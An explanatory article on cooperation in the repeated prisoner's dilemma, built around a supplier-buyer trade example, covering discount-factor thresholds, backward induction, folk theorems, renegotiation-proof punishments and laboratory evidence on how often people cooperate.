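# Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Reputation Earned by Reliable, Good-Faith Business Dealing

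## Why do two traders cheat when both would gain from honesty?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if they cooperated than if they both acted selfishly. Game theorists have studied it since 1950, and economists use it as a simple model of trade without an enforcer. A supplier may profit by shipping poor goods, and a customer by withholding payment. Yet a great deal of trade is honest. One explanation is that traders expect to meet again, or expect other people to hear how they behaved, and so have something to lose by cheating.

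A supplier and a buyer deal only once. The supplier sends either sound goods or junk. At the same time, the buyer sends either a good payment or one that will bounce, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. Game theorists call the honest move cooperating and the dishonest one defecting. The table lists the supplier's gain first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer is honest | Buyer cheats |
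| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier is honest | 10, 10 | −8, 16 |
| Supplier cheats | 16, −8 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer is honest, the supplier gets 10 by being honest and 16 by cheating. If the buyer cheats, the supplier loses 8 by being honest and breaks even by cheating. The supplier therefore does better by cheating whatever the buyer does. The buyer faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 0, when they could have earned 10 each by being honest.

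Neither trader has made a mistake in reasoning. Cheating brings each trader a small gain but causes the other a large loss. When the supplier switches from honesty to cheating against an honest buyer, the supplier gains 6 and the buyer loses 18. When both cheat, each ends up 10 worse off than if both had been honest.

Each trader gains by cheating even when certain that the other will be honest. A buyer who is sure of the supplier's honesty gets 16 by cheating and 10 by paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs for this argument to work. Promises don't remove the incentive to cheat. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) explains that an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, so if everyone announced their plans at once, nobody would want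 to reconsider. That is true when both traders announce that they will cheat, but when both promise to be honest, each then wants to cheat.

### The conditions, and two numbers that capture them

The four payoffs have standard names. T is the temptation, what a lone cheater gets (16 here). R is the reward for mutual honesty (10), P the punishment for mutual cheating (0), and S the "sucker's" payoff, what the lone honest trader gets (−8). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

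T > R > P > S.

T > R makes cheating the better reply to honesty, P > S makes it the better reply to cheating, and R > P makes mutual honesty better for both than mutual cheating. Many writers, among them Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, add a further condition:

2R > T + S.

Hofstadter (1983) explains in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* that, under this condition, partners who take turns cheating each other always earn less than partners who cooperate steadily. Here, taking turns would give each trader 16 one time and −8 the next, an average of 4, compared with 10 for staying honest.

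Adding the same amount to every payoff, or counting in another currency, doesn't affect the argument, so economists often rescale the game to make mutual honesty worth 1 and mutual cheating worth 0. Two numbers then describe the game. The gain from cheating, g, is the extra payoff a trader gets by cheating an honest partner instead of being honest too. The loss from being cheated, ℓ, is how far the honest trader's payoff falls below 0.

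g = (T − R) / (R − P) = (16 − 10) / 10 = 0.6

ℓ = (P − S) / (R − P) = (0 + 8) / 10 = 0.8

A supplier who cheats an honest buyer gains an extra six-tenths of what an honest deal is worth, so g = 0.6. The game is a dilemma whenever g and ℓ are both above zero. The two traders do better by both staying honest than by taking turns cheating each other if g < 1 + ℓ, which holds here because 0.6 < 1.8.

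The more two people stand to gain from a trade, the weaker the temptation to cheat is relative to that gain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill and Rose each own a cap but would rather have the other's, and each chooses in secret whether to hand theirs over. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at k times V, with k above 1, then g and ℓ both equal 1/(k − 1). For example, g is 1 if the other cap is worth twice one's own, and a half if it is worth three times as much. However large k is, g stays above zero, so a single swap is always a dilemma.

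### Where the game came from

In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy, wanted to test John Nash's new idea of equilibrium. They had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the same game a hundred times for pennies. When both cooperated, one player earned half a cent and the other a full cent. The temptation to cheat was stronger than the supplier's, with g equal to 1 for one player and 2 for the other.

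Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that the two players earned 40 and 65 cents over a hundred rounds. Always defecting, the equilibrium, would have earned them nothing and 50 cents, and always cooperating would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, one player cooperated 68 times and the other 78. Those counts fit the earnings only if both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. The players also logged remarks ("The stinker," one wrote after a defection). Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then one defected in round 99 and both in round 100.

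Flood and Dresher read this as evidence that people don't naturally play equilibrium strategies, and in *Some Experimental Games* (1958) Flood suggested supplementing the theory with a "split-the-difference principle". In written comments, which Roth reprints, Nash objected that the two men had played one long game rather than a hundred separate ones, because each could react to the other's earlier choices. He granted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium over a fixed hundred rounds, but said that with no known last round, cooperation backed by a threat of permanent defection would also be an equilibrium. He also predicted quite different results if players changed partners and learned nothing of earlier choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed the comments but kept their own interpretation. One pair of players could hardly settle the matter, but Nash had the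 stronger argument about what the experiment tested.

The report came out in 1952, and *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) describes it as apparently the first published account of the game. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, made up the story of the prisoners after he saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND while preparing a talk for psychologists at Stanford. In Hofstadter's version, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each gets two years. If one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five. If both confess, each gets four. Hofstadter thought newcomers would find a trade clearer, so he described a buyer and a dealer who leave closed bags for each other in a forest, either of which may be empty. Adding four to every prison payoff, with years counted as negative numbers, gives his payoffs for the bags.

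People usually credit Tucker with the name as well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the name's first appearance in print to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether the men with the table of payoffs or the man with the story discovered the game, and leaves the question open.

### When only one side can cheat

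In many sales, unlike a swap of closed bags, the buyer pays in advance, and after that only the supplier can cheat. Economists call this one-sided version the trust game. If the buyer doesn't buy, both get 0. If the buyer buys and the supplier honours the deal, each gains 10. If the supplier cheats, the supplier gains 16 and the buyer loses 8.

A supplier who already has the money gets 16 by cheating and 10 by delivering, and so cheats. A buyer who foresees this expects to lose 8 by paying and get 0 by not buying, and so doesn't buy. Both get 0, as they did when both could cheat, but here nobody has cheated. The loss is a sale that never took place, which is easy to overlook because it leaves no victim to complain.

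The buyer no longer has any temptation to resist, so the decision depends only on how likely the supplier is to deliver. If the buyer puts that probability at p, buying is worth 10p − 8(1 − p) on average, or 18p − 8, so the buyer should buy when p is more than 4/9, or about 44 per cent. (In the rescaled units the threshold is ℓ/(1 + ℓ). The supplier's temptation g matters only through its effect on what the buyer believes.) The two-sided game has no such threshold, because cheating beats honesty by at least 6 at every value of p.

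We can then define trust fairly exactly as the willingness to enter a deal in which the partner could cheat, based on how likely one thinks the partner is to be honest. A buyer who sees a 50 per cent chance of honesty trusts the supplier enough for this deal, but would not if the possible loss were larger.

Strangers apparently have little basis for estimating how likely the other is to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes on an "optional" prisoner's dilemma, in which each player may cooperate, cheat or decline to play. People who were free to decline earned more on average than people who had to play. But those who chose to play seem to have judged the other person by their own readiness to cooperate, not by any insight into that person's character.

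A reputation gives the buyer a better basis for judging a supplier. It is what others believe about how a party will behave, based on that party's record. Because it depends on their beliefs, an honest supplier new to town has none, and a dishonest supplier may have a good one for a while.

A trader can cheat without breaking a contract, so the record that counts includes more than broken contracts. For example, the buyer might order hinges for outdoor gates on a form that gives the size and quantity but omits the metal. The supplier knows what the hinges are for and ships a cheap kind that will rust through in a year. The hinges match every line of the order, but the buyer still loses 8 and the supplier still makes 16, so in the terms of the game the supplier has cheated. The supplier has not acted in good faith, which means dealing honestly, respecting the purpose of an agreement and not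 exploiting its gaps.

### Three reasons to be honest anyway

The prediction that both traders cheat assumes that no court can enforce their deal, neither cares about the other, and they have no future dealings to consider. Changing any one of these conditions can make honesty worthwhile, each in a different way.

Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments made the repeated game famous, counted making people honour contracts with strangers among the main jobs of government. If a court fines every cheater 7, the payoff from cheating an honest partner falls from 16 to 9. This is less than the 10 from honesty, so honesty is now the better reply to honesty. But a trader who expects to be cheated still prefers to cheat, because cheating yields −7 and honesty yields −8. With any fine between 6 and 8, mutual honesty and mutual cheating are therefore both equilibria, and which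 one occurs depends on what the traders expect of each other. Only a fine above 8 makes honesty the better choice whatever the partner does. If the court catches only half of all cheating, the fine must exceed 16, and a court that reads only the order form will never fine the supplier of the rusting hinges.

Caring about the partner has much the same effect. Suppose each trader counts the other's gains and losses at some fraction of their own. Cheating an honest partner gains a trader 6 and loses the partner 18, so it stops being attractive once the fraction passes one third. Being honest with a cheat costs the trader 8 and gives the cheat 16, so it becomes attractive only once the fraction passes one half. Two friends can therefore face the money payoffs in the table without being in a prisoner's dilemma. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,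 argues that the numbers in the table should stand for everything the players value, so compassion for a partner changes them.

Amadae (2015) argues in *Prisoners of Reason* that game theorists do not allow for people who keep an agreement simply because they made it. A theorist can reply by lowering a player's payoff for breaking a promise, like a private fine. Amadae would not accept this, because such payoffs depend only on the outcome and not on how it came about. The dispute matters less to the buyer, who only wants to know whether the supplier will deliver when no one is watching.

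The value of future dealings can also keep traders honest, without courts or conscience. While business continues, a supplier who is honest for the sake of later orders looks just like one who is honest by character. Hofstadter gives an example in which the two motives would lead to different behavior. After years of faithful exchange, a buyer secretly learns that the dealer is gravely ill and will die within a month or two. A buyer who valued only the trade now has every reason to leave an empty bag instead of payment. Experimenters can set a similar end to dealings. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared single games with games of a known, limited length to separate altruism from reputation building.

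A supplier earns 6 more today by cheating an honest buyer than by delivering the goods. But if cheating also reduces later profit by more than 6 in present value, even a supplier with no scruples and no fear of the law will deliver.

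## When do future dealings make honesty pay?

Suppose the supplier and the buyer trade every month and have set no date for their last deal. Each month they face the same choices and payoffs. The buyer pays honestly until the supplier cheats, then cheats every time after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A supplier who knows the buyer's strategy can earn 10 a month by staying honest, or 16 this month by cheating and nothing afterwards, because the best reply to a buyer who always cheats is to cheat too.

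Which is better depends on how much the supplier cares about next month's deal compared with this one. That weight is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A profit of 10 next month is worth 10δ today, a profit of 10 the month after is worth 10δ², and so on, so staying honest is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

(If V is the value of the whole series, then V = 10 + δV, because next month the supplier will face the same prospect again.) Honesty does at least as well as cheating when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16. In the rescaled units, where mutual honesty is worth 1, the condition is

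1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which means δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. At that value the later deals are worth exactly 6 today, which is what the supplier gains by cheating. Waiting to cheat later doesn't help, since the supplier faces the same choice every month. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the condition the same way in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and note that grim trigger is the strongest possible punishment. A supplier can always get at least 0 by cheating, so no buyer can threaten anything worse. If δ is below 0.375, no threat will keep the supplier honest month after month.

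δ depends on the supplier's impatience and, far more, on the chance that there will be no next deal. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explain that a firm that can borrow and lend freely has a discount factor of 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate from one deal to the next. If interest were all that mattered, the supplier would cheat only if r were above 167 per cent a month. If the chance of another deal is q, then δ = q/(1 + r). The two will do 1/(1 − q) deals on average, counting the present one. Leaving interest aside, the supplier stays honest if that average is at least 1 + g, or 1.6. So the supplier will send sound goods even if this deal seems slightly more likely than not to be the last.

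The condition has to hold for both partners. If the buyer is about to close the workshop and has a δ of 0.3, they will cheat, and a supplier who knows this will cheat too. Ivaldi and colleagues give a similar result for firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, at their customers' expense. When two equal firms share the profit, either can briefly take nearly all of it by undercutting the other, so g is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A firm with only 30 per cent of the market has more to gain by undercutting and less to lose afterwards, so its threshold is 0.7.

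### When cheating takes time to notice

So far the buyer has discovered bad goods before the next deal. Suppose instead that the supplier can cheat in k deals before the buyer finds out. Cheating is then worth

16(1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) = 16(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ),

and honesty is still worth 10/(1 − δ). The factor 1 − δ cancels, and honesty pays when

δ^k ≥ g/(1 + g).

For k = 1 this is the earlier condition. For k = 3, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.375, or about 0.72.

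A supplier may sell hinges that match the order form but rust through in a year. If the buyer orders a batch every month, the supplier can send twelve bad batches before the first one fails, so honesty pays only if δ is at least 0.92. Ignoring interest, the supplier must expect an average of nearly thirteen deals, compared with 1.6 when the buyer can see the fault at once.

δ^k is the weight the supplier gives today to the first deal after the discovery, and it must still be at least 0.375. The time until discovery therefore matters, not the number of deals made in the meantime. Weekly orders would help a buyer of bread, who can taste each loaf before ordering the next, but not a buyer of hinges that take a year to rust. The hinge buyer would do better to leave one hinge from each batch in salt water for a few days, which brings k back to 1.

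Evidence of cheating can be unreliable as well as late, as when a good supplier's parcel gets lost. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove that the partners' patience and the precision of what they observe together limit how strong their incentives can be.

### Why a known last deal is a problem

Now suppose the traders know they will do exactly ten deals. In the tenth, neither has any future business to lose, so both cheat, as they would in a single deal. In the ninth, both know they will cheat in the tenth whatever happens now, so honesty earns nothing later, and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

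Constant cheating is still not the best plan against every partner. If the buyer follows grim trigger, the supplier does best to be honest nine times and cheat in the tenth deal, which earns 106 if we ignore discounting. Cheating from the start earns only 16. But a buyer who foresees the supplier's plan does best to cheat in the ninth deal, which earns 96. The supplier should then cheat in the eighth, and so on. No pair of plans is stable unless both cheat throughout. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, shows that every equilibrium of the game leads to this outcome, including those in which players make threats they would not want to carry out.

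Reputation fails in the same way. Rasmusen retells Reinhard Selten's 1978 example of a chain store that faces possible rivals in twenty towns, one after another. The chain would like to fight the first rival to deter the other nineteen. But in the last town it has nobody left to deter, and fighting is costly, so it will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

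Rasmusen points out that cooperation unravels even if the traders don't know the exact date of the last deal, as long as they know that business will end before a fixed date, because the time that could remain shrinks as they go on. But if there is always a 10 per cent chance that the present deal is the last, the traders can expect as much future business after a hundred deals as they did at the start.

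Suppose two traders have a constant 10 per cent chance of stopping after each deal, and a law then forbids them to deal more than a thousand times. The chance that they ever reach the thousandth deal is less than one in 10^45. Yet with a last possible deal now fixed, backward induction, taken literally, implies that they should cheat from the beginning. It is hard to believe that anyone would. The argument needs 999 steps, and at each step both traders must be sure how the other will reason in all the later deals. A small chance that the partner is honest by character is enough to undermine the argument, as theorists of reputation found in the 1980s.

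*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* takes another way out and changes the definition of a solution. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player picks one probability of following grim trigger and uses it at every point in the game. Full cooperation over H deals is then a solution if

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

For the supplier and the buyer, this condition is 10(H − 1) ≥ 12, so three deals are enough. But using a single probability for every point rules out the plan that caused the problem, which was to be honest until the last deal and then cheat. A trader who keeps count can treat the tenth deal differently, so the result describes people who follow a general rule better than it describes people who calculate.

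Backward induction also depends on the single deal having only one equilibrium. In the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) describes a game that two people play twice. In each round they could earn 4 each, but either could get 5 by deviating. The single game has one equilibrium worth 3 each and another worth 1 each. They can therefore agree to play for 4 in the first round, then for 3 if both kept to the agreement and for 1 if either didn't. Deviating in the first round gains 1 but loses 2 in the second, so if they care enough about the second round, both comply in the first even though they know the second is the last.

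### What patience makes possible, and what it leaves open

When no last deal is in sight, cooperation is possible in many kinds of games. Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single game does. They do this by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after anyone deviates. Grim trigger is the same threat applied to the prisoner's dilemma.

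In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) went further and showed that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome in which each gets more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition, which in effect lets the group punish one member without punishing the rest. Players punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain, and anyone who fails to take part in a punishment becomes the next target, which makes it worthwhile to carry out each threat. In the prisoner's dilemma the two results cover the same outcomes, because the lowest payoff a partner can hold a trader to is 0, which is also what both get in the single deal.

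Economists call results of this kind folk theorems because they knew the basic idea well before anyone published it. The theorem shows that a great many outcomes are possible. Permanent cheating is always one, because if each trader expects the other to cheat forever, neither can gain by being honest. Unequal outcomes are possible too. Suppose the supplier cheats in every third deal, the buyer puts up with it, and any other cheating by either trader ends all honest dealing. The supplier then averages 12 a deal and the buyer 4. At δ = 0.75 this is an equilibrium, since a buyer who refuses would get less. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

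A δ above 0.375 therefore means that the two traders can be honest with each other out of self-interest, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be. Economists have often predicted honesty by also assuming that people settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them, but the theorem doesn't support that assumption.

### Would the partners carry out the punishment?

Under grim trigger, a single bad delivery leads the supplier and the buyer to cheat each other forever and earn nothing, although they could still earn 10 each by trading honestly. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that partners who can talk to each other would not do this. The supplier would apologize, the buyer would accept, and they would go back to honest trade because it is better for both. But if the supplier expects this from the start, the supplier loses nothing by cheating, and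 the threat no longer keeps the supplier honest.

Ray's two-round game has the same problem. After someone deviates in the first round, the players are supposed to play for 1 each, but both would prefer to talk again and play for 3 instead. If they can do that, deviating goes unpunished, so both lose the chance to earn 4 in the first round.

To avoid this, Farrell and Maskin look for weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria, which never lead to a situation that is worse for both partners than another situation the same equilibrium could lead to. Grim trigger fails this test because both partners do better when nobody has cheated than after somebody has. Farrell at first believed that only constant cheating would pass in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed otherwise by using punishments that benefit the punisher.

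In our example, suppose that a supplier who has cheated must send one sound delivery for no payment before normal trade can resume, and that the debt stands until this happens. The supplier loses 8 on the free delivery and the buyer gains 16. The buyer has no wish to cancel the punishment, since 16 is more than the 10 from a normal deal. The supplier accepts it if the trade that follows is worth more than 8 today:

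10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, which means δ ≥ 4/9, or about 0.44.

At any such δ, the prospect of the free delivery also deters cheating in the first place. The threshold is a little higher than the 0.375 for grim trigger because the loss from being cheated is larger than the gain from cheating. If the free delivery is only three-quarters of the usual size, it costs the supplier 6, the same as the gain from cheating, and δ = 0.375 is again enough. The buyer still gets 12 from it. In a short companion note, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) accept van Damme's correction and add that partners in the prisoner's dilemma need no more patience with this requirement than without it.

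The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable here, because the cheater can be left with nothing while the victim earns more than when both cooperated. When two firms compete on price, cutting prices to punish one also hurts the other. Farrell and Maskin calculate that such firms can share the full monopoly profit in a renegotiation-proof way only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The free-delivery arrangement doesn't depend on the theorem, because anyone can check it directly.

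Permanent cheating also passes this test, because two traders who always cheat are never in a situation worse than another their plan allows. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes the same about single-game equilibria in general. Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stronger test, which also compares each situation with other equilibria that pass the weak one. With patient partners in the prisoner's dilemma, the strong test rules out permanent cheating and keeps honest trade. In some other games, including price competition between two patient firms, nothing passes it.

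Other theorists have asked whether partners would be so ready to renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo in which the original agreement serves as a social norm, and either party can insist on returning to it at any time. They also describe work by Geir Asheim in which a partner who agrees to forget a punishment risks being cheated again under the new agreement. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a player may formally propose a new plan, and the others can deter such offers by treating the proposer worse and treating anyone who refuses the offer better. These replies work if both partners expect the norm to hold. The free delivery is a more convincing account of trade because it doesn't require two people to turn down something that would benefit them both.

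### Doubt about what the partner will do

The threshold g/(1 + g) doesn't contain ℓ, the loss from being cheated, so it would be 0.375 whether an honest trader stood to lose 8 or 8,000. This is because the derivation assumes that the buyer is following grim trigger, and a supplier who is certain of that needn't worry about being cheated. Real traders are rarely so certain. Even when both know all the rules and payoffs, each may be unsure which strategy the other has chosen, which economists call strategic uncertainty. One source of it is that people don't know how patient their partners are. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, work out when two players who are unsure of each other's δ can still cooperate fully through grim trigger.

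A player has more than two billion possible strategies over just five deals, by a count that Rasmusen cites, so theorists simplify. They assume that the partner either follows grim trigger or always cheats, and ask which of the two is better for a trader who is unsure of the partner's strategy. The table shows what each choice is worth to the supplier over all present and future deals.

| | Buyer follows grim trigger | Buyer always cheats |
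| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier follows grim trigger | 10/(1 − δ) | −8 |
| Supplier always cheats | 16 | 0 |

At δ = 0.75 the top left entry is 40. Let p be the probability the supplier gives to a buyer who follows grim trigger. Honesty is worth 40p − 8(1 − p) on average and cheating is worth 16p, so honesty is better when p is above 0.25. At δ = 0.5 the entry is only 20, and p must be above 0.67. In the rescaled units, the minimum probability is

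p = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

When traders expect to deal again, honesty is worthwhile if they have enough confidence in their partner, which is not true in a single deal. The longer they expect to keep dealing, the less confidence they need. The next table gives the minimum confidence, as a probability, for the supplier in the example and for one who would lose 20 instead of 8 when cheated.

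| δ | Loss of 8 when cheated | Loss of 20 when cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Honesty first becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.375, but at that value the supplier has to be certain that the buyer won't cheat. The equilibrium condition is therefore weak. At δ = 0.4, a supplier could be honest in equilibrium but would be foolish to try it with a buyer who might well cheat.

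A natural dividing line is the case of a trader who has no idea and gives each strategy an even chance. Setting p at one half, honesty is the better choice when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + ℓ, which means

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

Here the threshold is 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58, and it rises to 0.72 if the loss from being cheated is 20. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when δ is above this threshold, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's work on how players choose between equilibria. They gave priority to the equilibrium with the higher payoff for everyone, even when it was riskier, though Harsanyi later gave priority to the less risky one. Under their original rule, the supplier and the buyer would be honest at any δ above 0.375, and the loss from being cheated would again make no difference.

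Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, adapted the idea to games with no fixed end, for which Harsanyi and Selten's formal procedure doesn't work. They also explain why grim trigger can represent all honest strategies. It earns as much as any cooperative strategy against another cooperative partner, and it loses less than the others against a constant cheat because it is cheated only once. This comparison is a simplification, since a real partner may cheat occasionally or forgive a first offence. Forgiveness also makes the punishment lighter, and in Blonski and Spagnolo's theory partners can forgive more when cooperation is less risky to begin with.

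Dal Bó and Fréchette use the minimum probability to measure how well cooperation holds up when players doubt their partners. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set g and ℓ through the payoffs and δ through the chance that the game continues for another round, then test whether people cooperate more when cooperating requires less confidence in their partners.

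## How much do people cooperate when the game is repeated?

Experimenters can't keep two strangers trading for years, so they imitate a long relationship by leaving the players unsure when the game will end. Two people play a round of the prisoner's dilemma for money, and then a random draw decides whether they play another. If the chance of another round is always 0.75, they play four rounds on average and never know whether the current round is the last. A player who is indifferent to risk and wants to maximize total earnings from the match (all the rounds one pair plays together) should weigh the next round just as a trader with δ = 0.75 weighs the next deal.

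Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method of ending a repeated game at random in 1978. Reinhard Selten and others later objected that nobody believes an experiment can go on forever, so players could still reason backward from some latest possible round. Players don't seem to do this. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that when players were asked how many rounds they expected, they guessed 1.96 on average when the correct answer was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4. Cooperation also doesn't drop toward the end of a session, as it should if players expected the end.

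### Why the first experiments found so little

Roth and Murnighan found that 19 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.105, and 36 per cent when it was 0.895. Both g and ℓ were 0.5 in their game. At 0.895, cooperating was therefore worthwhile for anyone who thought there was at least a 6 per cent chance that their partner was following grim trigger, but almost two thirds defected. In their second experiment, in 1983, fewer people cooperated at 0.895 than at 0.5. Roth later called the results "equivocal".

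In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó pointed to flaws in the design. The players' opponent was the experimenter, who followed a fixed strategy that the players didn't know. Their pay wasn't proportional to the points they earned, since a prize went to the best player. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that each person played only one match under each condition and so had no chance to learn. Later experimenters had people play many matches under the same conditions, usually with a new partner each time.

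Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers of this later kind, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 players under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation chance. They estimated how first-round cooperation depends on g, ℓ and δ, then used the estimates to work out what Roth and Murnighan would have seen with more experienced players. The table gives the percentage who cooperate in the first round.

| Chance of another round | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
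| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roth and Murnighan's players | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| Predicted, first match | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Predicted, seventh match | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Predicted, fifteenth match | 20 | 50 | 81 |

In a first match, the longer future adds only 13 percentage points to cooperation, close to the 17 that Roth and Murnighan observed. By the fifteenth match it adds 61, though only 1,030 players got that far. The two authors were involved in the experiments that supplied two thirds of the choices, but they get the same main results from other people's data.

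For the supplier and the buyer, with g = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.8, the equation for the fifteenth match gives a cooperation rate of 44 per cent at δ = 0.5, 66 per cent at 0.75 and 77 per cent at 0.9. These rates are for strangers who know nothing about each other's past. Even at δ = 0.9, when each can expect ten deals, nearly a quarter would start by cheating.

### Meeting a threshold is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette also sorted the experiments by the two thresholds from the theory, the one at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium and the higher one at which it becomes risk-dominant. The table again shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round.

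| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

With experience, people mostly learn to defect when the game is expected to end too soon to support cooperation. When cooperation is an equilibrium, about half of people cooperate at the start, and about half still do after fifteen matches.

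One reason is that always defecting is also an equilibrium, so a player has to guess which equilibrium the partner will play. In one experiment, g was 1 and the chance of another round was 0.75, well above the 0.5 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. But ℓ was 8, so a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what a round of mutual cooperation earned. Cooperating made sense only for a player at least 80 per cent sure that the partner would cooperate too, and hardly anyone cooperated.

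Cooperation can be uncommon even when it is risk-dominant. It was risk-dominant in two experiments with a continuation chance of 0.875. In one, g and ℓ were both a third, and 86 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh match. In the other, g was a half and ℓ was 3.5, and only about a third of players cooperated in that round. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player had to be at least 5 per cent confident that the partner would cooperate in the first experiment, and at least 35 per cent confident in the second.

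This minimum confidence predicts cooperation better than either threshold does alone. By the fifteenth match, when the minimum is below one half, cooperation is about 11 points higher for each 10 points the minimum is lower. When the minimum is above one half, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in single deals, even if cooperation is an equilibrium. A simpler measure, how far δ is above the risk-dominance threshold, predicts cooperation about as well. The two measures are so closely correlated in the existing experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not say which is better.

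### What people carry from one partner to the next

If doubt about their partners keeps people from cooperating, their behavior should change as they learn what partners are like, and it does. Players are 12 percentage points more likely to open a match by cooperating if their last partner opened that way than if that partner opened by defecting, even though the new partner is almost always someone else.

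People are also about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a match of 15 rounds than after one of 5, even though match length is random and the chance of another round hasn't changed. Some players may not understand the odds, and others may only appreciate the value of cooperation after a long run of it. Either way, two groups that start with similar doubts and play by the same rules can end up cooperating at different rates because they happened to get different partners and match lengths.

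Players who cooperate in the first round of their first match are 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of later matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that gender, patience, attitude to risk or training in economics predicts cooperation where cooperation is an equilibrium.

### Which strategies people follow

The theory of repeated games explains cooperation by the threat of punishment, so it matters whether people punish. Their strategies are hard to observe because two players who cooperate in every round never show whether they would have punished a defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate strategies from many matches by the same person. They assume that each player sticks to one strategy but sometimes makes mistakes, and find the mix of strategies that makes the observed choices most likely. In a separate experiment, they had players write down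 a strategy, and the two methods gave similar answers.

In 15 of the 17 conditions where researchers have estimated players' strategies, most players follow one of three: always defecting, grim trigger, or tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move). Hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally.

One of Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments had payoffs very close to the supplier's and the buyer's (g = 0.67 and ℓ = 0.87). An estimated 76 per cent of players always defected at δ = 0.5, but only 11 per cent did at δ = 0.75. Cooperation was an equilibrium in both cases, but the minimum confidence a player needed that the other would cooperate fell from about 72 per cent to 27 per cent. At δ = 0.75, 21 per cent followed tit for tat and 4 per cent grim trigger, and most of the rest followed variants that punish later or for longer.

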